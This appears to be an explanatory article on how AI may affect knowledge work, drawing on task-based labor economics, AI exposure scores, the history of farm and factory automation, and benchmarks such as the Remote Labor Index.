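# AI, jobs and the value of human experience

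## Jobs, tasks and two kinds of knowledge

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. For most of its history it mainly changed farms and factories. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the debate has moved to knowledge work, such as law, accounting, programming and administration, which consists mainly of handling information. ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and can write, summarize, answer questions and produce computer code. Economists, AI companies and governments disagree about how much paid work AI will leave for people, and about whether experience, judgment or a preference for dealing with people will protect any of it.

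Some expect AI to displace knowledge workers in large numbers, faster than new jobs can absorb them. Others expect jobs to adapt, with people handing part of their work to AI and taking up work that does not exist yet. Others think experience will keep its value because experienced workers know things that AI cannot easily learn. And some think many buyers will still want a person to serve them, even where a machine could.

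One person can hold several of these views at once, such as fearing for a trainee's job but not for her boss's. Most of the data come from the United States and may be a poor guide to countries with different wages, laws and ways of organizing work.

### A job is a bundle of tasks

Machines usually take over particular pieces of work within an occupation, and rarely the whole occupation at once. Economists therefore study tasks, the individual pieces of work that make up a job.

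The usual source for the tasks that make up American jobs is O\*NET, a Labor Department database. Its entry *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, 13 of them "core" and 15 "supplemental", and rates the importance of each on a scale up to 100. Bookkeepers record information in accounting software (94), check figures and postings for errors (92), receive and bank cash and checks (87), note discrepancies in the records (82) and match order forms with invoices (78). They also prepare payroll, respond to questions about accounts and answer the phone. Two thirds of the clerks who answered O\*NET's survey reported constant contact with other people.

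A program that reads invoices can do the matching. It can't go to the bank, and it may or may not be good at getting a reluctant supplier to admit a mistake. The question of whether AI will replace bookkeepers is therefore too broad, and should be split into which of the 28 tasks AI can do and what happens to the people who do the others.

### Three effects on the demand for labor

The standard way to reason about what follows comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). The paper separates three effects on the demand for labor, which is roughly how much human work employers want to pay for.

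The displacement effect reduces demand for human work, because machines do some of the tasks and employers need fewer hours of work for the same output. The productivity effect increases demand. Automation makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and both create work in the tasks that machines still do not do. The creation of new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, also increases demand. It works when people have a comparative advantage in the new tasks, meaning that they give up less by doing them than machines would, even if the machines could do them better.

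An invented bookkeeping firm shows why the total can rise or fall. Suppose the firm spends ten hours a month on each client, six of them entering and matching records and four checking the books and talking to the client. It pays its staff $30 an hour and charges each client $400 a month. Software then takes over the six hours of records work, and competition pushes the price down to $200. Displacement has cut the work per client to four hours. If the lower price brings in twice as many clients, the firm needs eight hours of work for every ten it needed before, and somebody loses hours. If it brings in three times as many, the firm needs twelve. Total hours stay the same if the firm ends up with two and a half times as many clients.

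Because the books are always up to date, the firm can add a new task, selling each client an hour of cash-flow advice a month. With twice as many clients, that extra hour brings the firm back to exactly ten.

Demand does not always grow that much. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per worker goes up, but shoppers do not need many more groceries, so three jobs disappear.

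The same sums explain the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and not to the owners of capital. Economists also calculate it for a single industry or firm, as a part of value added, which is sales minus what the firm buys from its suppliers. Ignoring those purchases, the bookkeeping firm started out paying $300 of every $400 in wages, a labor share of 75%. After the software arrives it pays $120 of every $200, or 60%. If its clients triple, the wage bill grows from $300 to $360 for each original client, and the labor share still falls. Workers as a group earn more while getting a smaller slice. In symbols,

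$$\text{total pay} = \text{value added} \times \text{labor share},$$

and automation raises the first factor while lowering the second. New tasks push the labor share back up: if clients pay $40 for the hour of advice, the firm's share rises from 60% to 62.5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model gives the same signs in general. Automation always lowers the labor share of value added, new tasks always raise it, and only the effect of automation on total labor demand is left open.

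Which effect has been stronger is an empirical question. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to American industries and attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. But new kinds of work continued to appear. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that first appeared after 1970. Such jobs may not appear at the time workers are displaced, or suit those workers.

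### Employment, unemployment, hiring and wages

A fall in demand for labor can appear in several statistics, and people who argue about AI and jobs often misunderstand each other because they are looking at different ones. Employment counts people who have jobs. Unemployment counts people without jobs who are looking for one, so a discouraged worker who stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed, despite still having no job.

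Hiring is the number of people who start jobs. It can nearly stop without anyone being fired, and employment then shrinks slowly as people quit or retire. The difference between weak hiring and layoffs matters for AI because, as Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas attributes the recent fall in young Americans' employment to weak hiring rather than layoffs.

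Average wages can rise without anyone getting a raise, because the average depends on who is employed. If an office has two senior clerks earning $60,000 and two juniors earning $40,000, average pay is $50,000. If one junior leaves and the employer does not fill the post, the average rises to about $53,300.

Even without that quirk, pay and employment can move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compared two occupations in which computers automated routine tasks over about forty years. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. In accounting, software automated the simpler parts of the job, so the remaining work needed more expertise and fewer people were qualified to do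 it. For inventory clerks, it automated the most expert parts, so more people could do the job and competition pushed pay down. Predicting how automation will affect an occupation therefore requires knowing how much expertise the automated tasks needed, as well as how many there were.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Tasks are often hard for newcomers because of the knowledge they require, which can be codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is written down, and people can learn it from books or procedures. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. A bread recipe is codified knowledge, while knowing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough is tacit. An apprentice can learn that feel by working beside a baker for a few months.

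Bookkeepers use both kinds of knowledge. The company's code for travel expenses is codified. The suspicion that something is wrong with an invoice, even though every box on it is correct, is largely tacit and comes from having seen thousands of invoices. Whether to hold up the payment and risk offending an old supplier is a matter of judgment, which means deciding what matters and what to do when rules and data do not settle the question. Judgment draws on tacit knowledge but is not quite the same thing, since two people with the same feel for invoices can disagree about whether to hold up the payment.

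In Davis's account, the distinction matters for AI because one task can play opposite roles in two people's jobs. Applying textbook knowledge is the expert part of a new graduate's work but a chore for a colleague with twenty years' experience. If AI can reproduce codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge, it competes with the graduate but complements the experienced colleague, making her remaining contribution more valuable.

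What AI can do need not match what people can write down, because a language model learns from examples of finished work as well as from stated rules.

### What an AI exposure score measures

Applying the task framework to a whole economy requires estimating which tasks AI can affect. An AI exposure score is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), written by a team mostly from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

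They assessed each of the 19,265 tasks then listed in O\*NET by asking whether access to an LLM would let a worker of average skill finish it in at most half the time with no loss of quality. A task was labeled E0 if the answer was no, E1 (direct exposure) if a chatbot alone would be enough, and E2 if the saving needed extra software that someone could build around the model. Human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model applied the test. In the main version of the score, an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0, and core tasks weigh twice as much as supplemental ones.

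Here is the arithmetic for a cut-down bookkeeper with four of the 28 tasks. The labels are guesses for the sake of illustration.

| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and summarize financial data | Core | 1/3 | E1 | 0.33 |
| Match order forms with invoices | Core | 1/3 | E2 | 0.17 |
| Compile budget data and documents | Supplemental | 1/6 | E1 | 0.17 |
| Prepare bank deposits | Supplemental | 1/6 | E0 | 0 |

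The score is 0.67. It would be 0.50 with no credit for E2 and 0.83 with full credit. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% had at least half.

The 19% figure measures exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues define "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so it is not a forecast of job losses. For example, they label prescribing allergy medication E2 but note that a human must still make the final decision. Even when a task takes half the time, someone still has to do it. Employers may also never buy the software, or the law may forbid its use. Where the time saving is real, the number of jobs still depends on what happens to demand and on what else people start doing, as in the bookkeeping firm example.

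The scores are also less precise than their decimal places suggest, because half credit for E2 is a convention. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the 2023 ratings to count the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. These counts differ only in how they treat software that nobody had built yet.

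The ratings are also out of date. The 2023 instructions told raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, this time for a system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. In the version of their index that they adjusted to match observed use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

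A harder problem is that a list of tasks may leave out what makes someone good at the job. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their method may miss skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job", and that if jobs do not break down into tasks, most of their analysis fails. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues that shows some sign of this problem. It applied the 2023 test with three newer AI models as raters, and average exposure varied 3.6-fold between them. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work, where tacit knowledge and judgment matter a lot.

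Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, makes the related criticism that exposure scores measure whether a machine can perform a task but not what the person contributes to it. Gan rated every O\*NET task by how much of it is execution (producing a first version) as opposed to evaluation (judging whether that version is right). The average scores of four human raters matched Gan's fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81 on 200 randomly chosen tasks, but the raters disagreed a good deal among themselves, which suggests that the boundary between execution and evaluation is not obvious.

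The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is similarly cautious about exposure. It published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* alongside its job projections for 2025 to 2035, and warned that any effects on employment are "highly uncertain". According to the trade publication TechInformed, the bureau combined five outside measures, three based on what AI could do in theory and two on how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It then sorted occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure relative to one another. Separately, BLS staff use exposure estimates to decide which occupations to research more closely, and the estimates are not reliable enough to support much more than that.

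## How automation changed farm and factory work

Machines took over much of the work in American farming and manufacturing. Each worker came to produce far more, and both industries ended up with fewer workers. Total employment in the country still grew, but the people whose jobs disappeared often did worse than the totals suggest.

### Farming since 1900

Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 1.9% in 2000, according to US Department of Agriculture (USDA) figures. The table shows those shares next to farm counts from Effland and Dimitri's *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (2005).

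| Year | Share of workers in farming | Number of farms (millions) | Average size (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 5.7 | 146 |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 6.3 | 151 |
| 1945 | 16% | 5.9 | 195 |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.9 | 376 |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 2.1 | 441 |

Until 1945 farming's share of the workforce fell mainly because other industries were growing, and the number of farms barely changed. Most of the people who left farms did so after that. More people moved off farms in the 1950s alone than still lived on them in 2000, according to Historical Statistics of the United States. Early in the twentieth century farms kept 22 million work animals, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. By 1970 tractors and other machines had replaced the animals, and half the farms were gone.

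Between 1948 and 2023, U.S. farm output grew by 210% while the labor that went into it fell by 76%, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*. A given amount of labor therefore produced about thirteen times as much in 2023 as in 1948. Machines were only part of the reason, because farmers also roughly doubled their use of purchased supplies such as fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, and breeders improved the crops and animals.

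Cheaper food did not create enough extra demand to keep workers on farms, because people can only eat so much. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on the economics of AI, Imas describes how Americans spent a shrinking share of their income on food while workers moved into factories and then into services. For a while, the country grew more crops than it could sell. Effland and Dimitri describe how, when prices fell, farmers who had borrowed from the government handed over crops instead of repaying the loans, and the surplus piled up in government warehouses.

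The move out of farming took about seventy years, and many families made it gradually. In 1945, 27% of farmers also worked off the farm. By 1970, 54% of farm households had some off-farm income, and by the early 2000s 93% did. The worst period for farmers had little to do with machines. Export demand collapsed after the First World War, prices crashed in 1920 and 1921, and widespread bankruptcies followed.

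### Factory jobs, robots and trade

Factory employment grew alongside mechanization for a long time before it shrank. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Albrecht (2026) summarizes James Bessen's research on the reasons. Power looms cut the labor needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that sales soared, and the number of textile workers rose for decades. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further automation cut jobs. Employment in the steel and car industries followed the same pattern.

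American manufacturing employment peaked at about 19.6 million in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It fell to about 17.3 million by 2000 and about 11.5 million by early 2010, then rose to 12.8 million by June 2019. Automation doesn't explain the whole decline, because imports from China surged during its steepest part and the 2000s had two recessions.

Separating the causes requires a comparison between places that automation hit hard and places that it hardly touched. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, made one for industrial robots, meaning machines that run without an operator and that a factory can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. (A loom or a conveyor belt does not count.) They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and calculated how exposed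 each one was to robots:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{\text{industries}} \left(\text{industry's share of local jobs}\right) \times \left(\text{robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry}\right)$$

Suppose carmakers add 40 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants then has an exposure of 8 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo made this calculation across 19 industries, adjusting each one's robot count for the industry's growth.

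Comparing the two towns could still mislead, because American carmakers might buy robots in response to a strike or another local problem that would have eliminated jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used only the part of robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in Europe, where American problems should matter less. They also checked that the most exposed zones had not already been on a different path between 1970 and 1990.

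Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers in a US commuting zone lowered the share of its population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Only about a third of the losses were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in shops, construction and personal services, as people with less money spent less locally. Workers in roughly the bottom third of the wage distribution lost the most, and Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with a master's degree or doctorate.

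The national effect is harder to estimate because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper cars and from the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to add those gains and estimated that 3.3 jobs were lost per robot, or about 400,000 in all. Manufacturing lost nearly four million jobs over the same years, so robots explain a small part of the decline. By the same local method, Chinese imports cut employment 2.5 times as much as robots did. Investment in computers and other machinery had no negative effect.

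The effect of robots on jobs has varied over time. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied the method to 2004–2016 and found that employment in exposed zones fell early on but rose later, with no fall over the whole period. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found the same pattern in nearly the same years. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend their period to 2014, their estimate of the employment loss is 40% smaller, but their estimate of the wage loss is 40% larger. They suggest that some jobs may have come back because pay had fallen.

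All of these estimates rest heavily on one industry. Carmakers and related manufacturers accounted for 81% of new American robots between 2004 and 2016, and Altindag and colleagues calculate that their 19 industries provide about as much statistical information as two would. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that dropping the car industry does not change their result, but a figure such as 3.3 jobs per robot is still a poor guide to any other technology.

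Studies of single firms, by contrast, often find that robots create jobs. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found that employment at American plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 rose by 15% relative to similar plants that did not. The plants without robots lost jobs, apparently because their competitors had become more efficient. A company can therefore truthfully report that automation led it to hire, even if employment across its industry is falling.

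### Germany had more robots and no net loss

Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method on 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Robots did reduce manufacturing employment. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the same researchers estimated the loss at two factory jobs per robot, or about 275,000 full-time jobs over the twenty years. New service jobs, mostly in local firms that serve other businesses, fully offset this loss.

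German factories also handled the change differently. Many kept their workers and moved them to new tasks, which were often better paid and less routine. Dauth and colleagues found that job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests that labor institutions matter, though a comparison between districts can't prove it. Like the American studies, theirs compares places and can miss nationwide effects.

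Factories had 4.66 million robots in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which uses counts from the International Federation of Robotics.

### What happened to the workers themselves

Employment in Germany stayed stable, but some people fared much better than others. Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plants gained, while those who had to move to another plant or industry usually took a pay cut and did not easily recover. Young people bore most of the reduction in factory work because plants kept existing staff and hired fewer beginners. Many young people started out in services instead, and more of them chose university over vocational training. Dauth and colleagues think this may have left them better off in the long run.

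In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used Dutch tax records for about 333,000 industrial workers from 2009 to 2020 to compare people whose tasks robots could do, such as routine production workers, with everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, wages fell by about 5.4% for the first group and rose by about 3.4% for the others. However, firms that buy robots already tend to employ people with higher earning potential, especially in jobs that robots can't do. Following the same individuals over time shrinks the effects to about a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain. Workers whose tasks robots could do were also less likely to stay employed and worked fewer hours.

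American workers displaced by robots often stopped working altogether. In *Robots and Non-Participation*, Di Giacomo and Lerch estimate that each robot added between 1993 and 2014 pushed four people out of the labor force, meaning the people who have a job or are looking for one. Lerch's earlier estimate, in *Robots and nonparticipation in the US*, was two. Lerch found no sign that displaced workers moved to places with fewer robots, although economists expect moving to be one of the main ways people adjust. According to Di Giacomo and Lerch, younger people responded by gaining skills, while older workers left the labor force permanently, through early retirement or disability insurance.

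The last point seems to conflict with a finding by Altindag and colleagues that fewer people applied for federal disability insurance in zones with more robots. Applications fell by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents for each extra robot per thousand workers, and they fell most at ages 55 to 64. Both findings can be true. Some displaced workers may have gone onto disability benefits while a larger number kept their jobs, perhaps because robots had taken over the heavy lifting. The study of applications also covers 2004 to 2016, when job losses were smaller.

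National employment can therefore recover within a few years while a particular 58-year-old machinist never works again.

### Where the new jobs came from

Some workers who left farms and factories went into existing occupations, such as nursing or selling insurance, while others went into new kinds of work. David Autor and three co-authors measured this new work in *New Frontiers*, a 2024 paper, using the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. The bureau builds the index from people's descriptions of their jobs on census forms and revises it each decade. The team compared successive editions to find new titles and estimated how many people worked under them. About six in ten Americans at work in 2018 had a job title that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician or sommelier.

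The figure is a total for 78 years, and the share depends heavily on the starting year and the method. The MIT Stone Center found that only 18% of workers were in jobs that appeared after 1970. A new job title can also be a specialty that has split off from an old job, as when a doctor's practice divides into two.

Autor's team also compared the wording of patents with descriptions of occupations to find which technologies produced new work. New job titles appeared mainly where inventions extended what workers could produce, and much less where inventions took over workers' tasks. Between 1940 and 1980, most new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has shifted toward well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation's job-destroying effect has also grown stronger since about 1980, while the job-creating effect of other inventions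 has not. New work kept appearing, but the better-paid jobs became harder for factory workers without degrees to get.

### Two readings of the same history

Optimists point out that people have often predicted mass unemployment and been wrong. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" around 1930. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief wrote, "I do not see that new industries can employ everybody who wants a job". Acemoglu and Restrepo, who are themselves concerned about robots, note that neither prediction had come true.

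Optimists can also point to estimates by Oberfield and Raval of how readily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, cited in the LessWrong forum essay *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed*. When wages rose by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms increased their machines per worker by only 0.5% to 0.7%. As long as that increase stays below 1%, having more machines tends to raise workers' share of income. The economist Anton Korinek expects AI to push it above 1% and eventually to push wages below what people need to live on, a prediction that data on past machines cannot settle.

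Pessimists respond by comparing workers to horses. According to Albrecht, the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, even as steam engines and railroads spread. That rise was a poor guide to the effect of later machines. By 1960 farms had only about 3 million horses and mules, because tractors could do their work and nobody found other work for most of them. On this view, people have done well so far because earlier machines did only some of what people do, and AI may be the first that does nearly all of it.

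### Albrecht's reply to the horse comparison

Albrecht rejects the comparison between workers and horses because horses "basically had one job" and people have many. For workers to be displaced as horses were, every dollar people spend, including the money they save through automation, would have to go to products designed, made, shipped and sold without human work. That has not happened so far. In 1929 most American consumer spending went to goods, and today about two thirds goes to services, where more of each dollar goes to workers' pay.

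He adds a calculation to show how extreme the horse outcome is. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely and the other 15% of spending goes to things like surgery, elder care and live performance, with human labor making up at least 30% of their cost. Workers would still receive

$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$$

or 4.5% of all income.

This standard is too easy to meet. Even horses would meet it, since the 3 million that remained were about a ninth of the 1920 number. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the later one covers only farms and includes mules. Whether a farm horse was kept depended on whether its work was worth more than its feed. The equivalent question for people is whether wages will cover a decent living, and wages can fall far short of that without human labor disappearing.

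The 4.5% is not reassuring either. Workers now get very roughly two thirds of national income. For their total pay to stay the same at a 4.5% share, the economy would have to grow to about fifteen times its current size, which takes about 90 years at 3% growth a year and 28 years at 10%. Albrecht is right that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more, but the economy would have to grow first. He also calls 4.5% "the absolute lowest possible bound", though both numbers behind it are assumptions. If only 5% of spending went to work of that kind, the share would be 1.5%.

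Albrecht also points out that industries that buy the most software pay 67% of their value added to workers, against 55% in those that buy the least. But this does not show that software protected the jobs, because industries with many office workers buy a lot of software for them to use.

Albrecht's better argument is about where the money saved through automation goes, and the history of farming supports it. But the money Americans saved on food went to people because the growing industries had to hire them. A tractor could not run a shop, teach a class or keep a company's books. AI could enter the old industry and the industries replacing it at about the same time. Albrecht accepts that this could happen but thinks it unlikely to happen everywhere at once.

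Unlike horses, people also buy things, and their spending decides what the economy produces. If enough of them want a human teacher or nurse, somebody will be paid to be one. That protection depends on how income is distributed. If most of it goes to the owners of AI systems, their preferences will decide how many teachers and nurses have work.

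## The case that AI will displace knowledge workers

People who left farming could move into industries that still needed them. Those who expect AI to displace knowledge workers doubt that this will happen again. Tawil calls this group "the alarmed". It includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek. Tawil adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Elon Musk have expressed similar views.

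The argument that AI will displace knowledge workers depends on four claims: that AI will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, that it will do them for less money than people, that employers will switch to it within years, and that the people who lose their jobs will have no comparable work to move to because AI will be doing that too. The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, if AI can do the work but employers take forty years to adopt it, most of today's knowledge workers will have retired first.

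### Task encroachment

Economists used to think about automation in terms of what machines could not do. In one influential version, from the early 2000s, machines could do routine tasks, which follow rules that someone can spell out, but not non-routine tasks, which depend on tacit knowledge. A programmer could write the rules for adding up a ledger but not for recognizing a face. In another version, machines could not do tasks that need social intelligence.

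The economist Daniel Susskind argues that attempts to identify tasks machines cannot do keep failing. He considers it safer to assume that machines will gradually take on more and more tasks, in no predictable order, a process he calls task encroachment. The claim that machines could not do tasks requiring tacit knowledge assumed that they must work the way people do, by following steps that somebody can explain. Systems that learn from examples do not need the explanation, so they can recognize a face even though nobody can write down how to do it.

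When a machine does something people thought required a human, they also tend to revise their view of what does. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he began to promote "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. For a while, these teams seemed stronger than a person or a computer alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the best existing chess program without losing any of a hundred games, and a human partner may now add nothing to a computer's play.

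Task encroachment is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will never do a particular task. But it doesn't predict when AI will do a task, and it doesn't mean that machines will do everything they can do. Robots that fold laundry exist, for example, but a cleaner costs less. Susskind expects some work to remain for people, but in a remark that Tawil quotes, he worries that "there might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it".

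Amodei bases his timeline on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models' general abilities improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the pattern holds for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### Tests on real professional work

Two tests of AI on professional work gave very different results in March 2026. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than those of human professionals 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI system matched the professionals on 4.17% of projects.

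GDPval mostly covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the Remote Labor Index covers complete projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 in 23 categories of work, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which pulls the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

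Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. An AI agent, a model that can carry out many steps on a computer by itself, gets the brief and the files. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, though they spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison.

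When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. These were mostly small jobs. The professionals' versions had cost $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the $143,991 cost of the whole set. Many of the failures were crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight minutes requested, and another drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

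Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, or about 99 projects. The earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The best result had risen about tenfold in eight months. Tawil's paper, published in April, cites the low score at the time as evidence for "the patient", who expect AI to change work over decades, but by November the index was some of the best evidence for the alarmed.

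The index leaves out a lot of knowledge work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear and work that judges could not easily check in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming. Each brief contains everything needed to do the job, because it came from the professional who had already done it. In many offices, finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work, and the index does not measure whether AI has the judgment to do that.

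The test is hard on AI in one respect, because it compares each agent's work with a successful project by an experienced professional. A second freelancer would sometimes fall short of that standard, but Mazeika and colleagues do not estimate how often.

Progress may also slow before AI becomes reliable. Tawil describes an MIT working paper that found steady improvement across many kinds of work but projected that near-perfect performance would come well after 2029.

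### Whether AI is cheaper

AI systems can work at any hour, and employers pay no health insurance or payroll tax for them. Top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so their clients have a strong reason to want AI to do whatever work it can.

But a firm that uses AI also has to pay someone to check the work, and to redo it when it is bad. Suppose an analyst takes seven hours to write a report at $60 an hour, which comes to $420. An AI system produces a draft for $10, and the analyst spends two hours checking it, which costs $120. If the draft is no good, the analyst writes the report from scratch. If the draft is good enough with probability *p*, the expected cost in dollars is

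$$10 + 120 + (1 - p) \times 420$$

This is less than $420 only if *p* is above 130/420, or 31%. A system that succeeds 4.17% of the time, like the best one on the Remote Labor Index in March 2026, would add about $112 to the cost of each report. One that succeeds 41.3% of the time would save about $43, and one at 90% would save $248. The projects in the index are not analysts' reports, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how AI can improve for years without being worth using for a task and then quickly become worth using.

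The price of the AI system hardly matters in this example. Doubling it to $20 raises the break-even success rate from 31% to 33%. That weakens one objection to the alarmed view, that AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers and will have to raise prices later. (Tawil notes that Amodei disputes the claim about selling below cost and says that running Anthropic's models is very profitable.) Checking time matters far more. Doubling it from two hours to four raises the break-even rate to 60%.

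The example also depends on the analyst catching every bad draft. A court can throw out a legal brief over a single invented case. When mistakes are that serious and hard to spot, a lawyer may have to read everything, however good the system is. The claim that AI will be cheaper is therefore most convincing for work that people can check quickly.

### How fast employers will switch

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He suspects AI capable of doing most jobs will exist in much less than five years, but he allows the extra time because companies adopt new technology slowly. He thinks startups will speed up adoption by helping older firms install AI, and that if this fails, startups will take those firms' customers while employing far fewer people.

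Companies have started using AI quickly. According to Tawil, 47.6% of American businesses had a paid AI subscription by February 2026, though the figure comes from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Reorganizing a firm around AI can take a generation, far longer than buying a subscription. Factories took more than forty years to redesign their floors to make the most of electricity. Old computer systems, professional licensing and unclear liability for AI's mistakes could cause similar delays.

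Amodei answers that slow adoption "merely buys us time". He is right that a delay does not refute the argument, but its length matters a great deal. If offices take thirty years to change, most of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and younger ones choose other careers, but if they take five, it has to happen through layoffs and a collapse in hiring.

In Tawil's account, those alarmed about AI's effect on jobs accept that firms will need people to direct AI systems and check their output for some time, especially in law, medicine and finance. They also accept that therapists and judges are probably safe for now. But they expect firms to need far fewer junior staff, which is why Amodei's forecast is about entry-level jobs.

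### Why new jobs might not absorb the displaced

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course as farming, where machines did more and more of the work and people eventually moved to other jobs. He accepts that account of farming. He also accepts that workers can gain during such a transition, because when machines do 90% of a job, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%.

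AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. Amodei says that in two years AI went from barely being able to finish a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers. He adds that speed alone makes the transition more painful but does not prevent an eventual recovery.

His more serious argument is that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans". Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so if a technology disrupted only one of them, graduates could switch to the other two. AI could disrupt all three at once, and its general abilities would also make it good at many of the new jobs that normally appear when old ones vanish.

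AI companies also deliberately fix their models' weaknesses. Earlier machines often left gaps for people to fill. If a machine makes widgets but workers have to load the raw material, and loading takes 1% as much effort as making the widgets by hand, the same workers can produce 100 times as many. But when an AI model does badly at a task, its developer can collect examples of that task and train the next model on them. Image generators, for example, soon stopped drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers.

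AI seems to be advancing from the level of a mediocre programmer to that of a very strong one. Amodei worries that it will affect people of lower intellectual ability in every field at once, and that retraining won't protect them.

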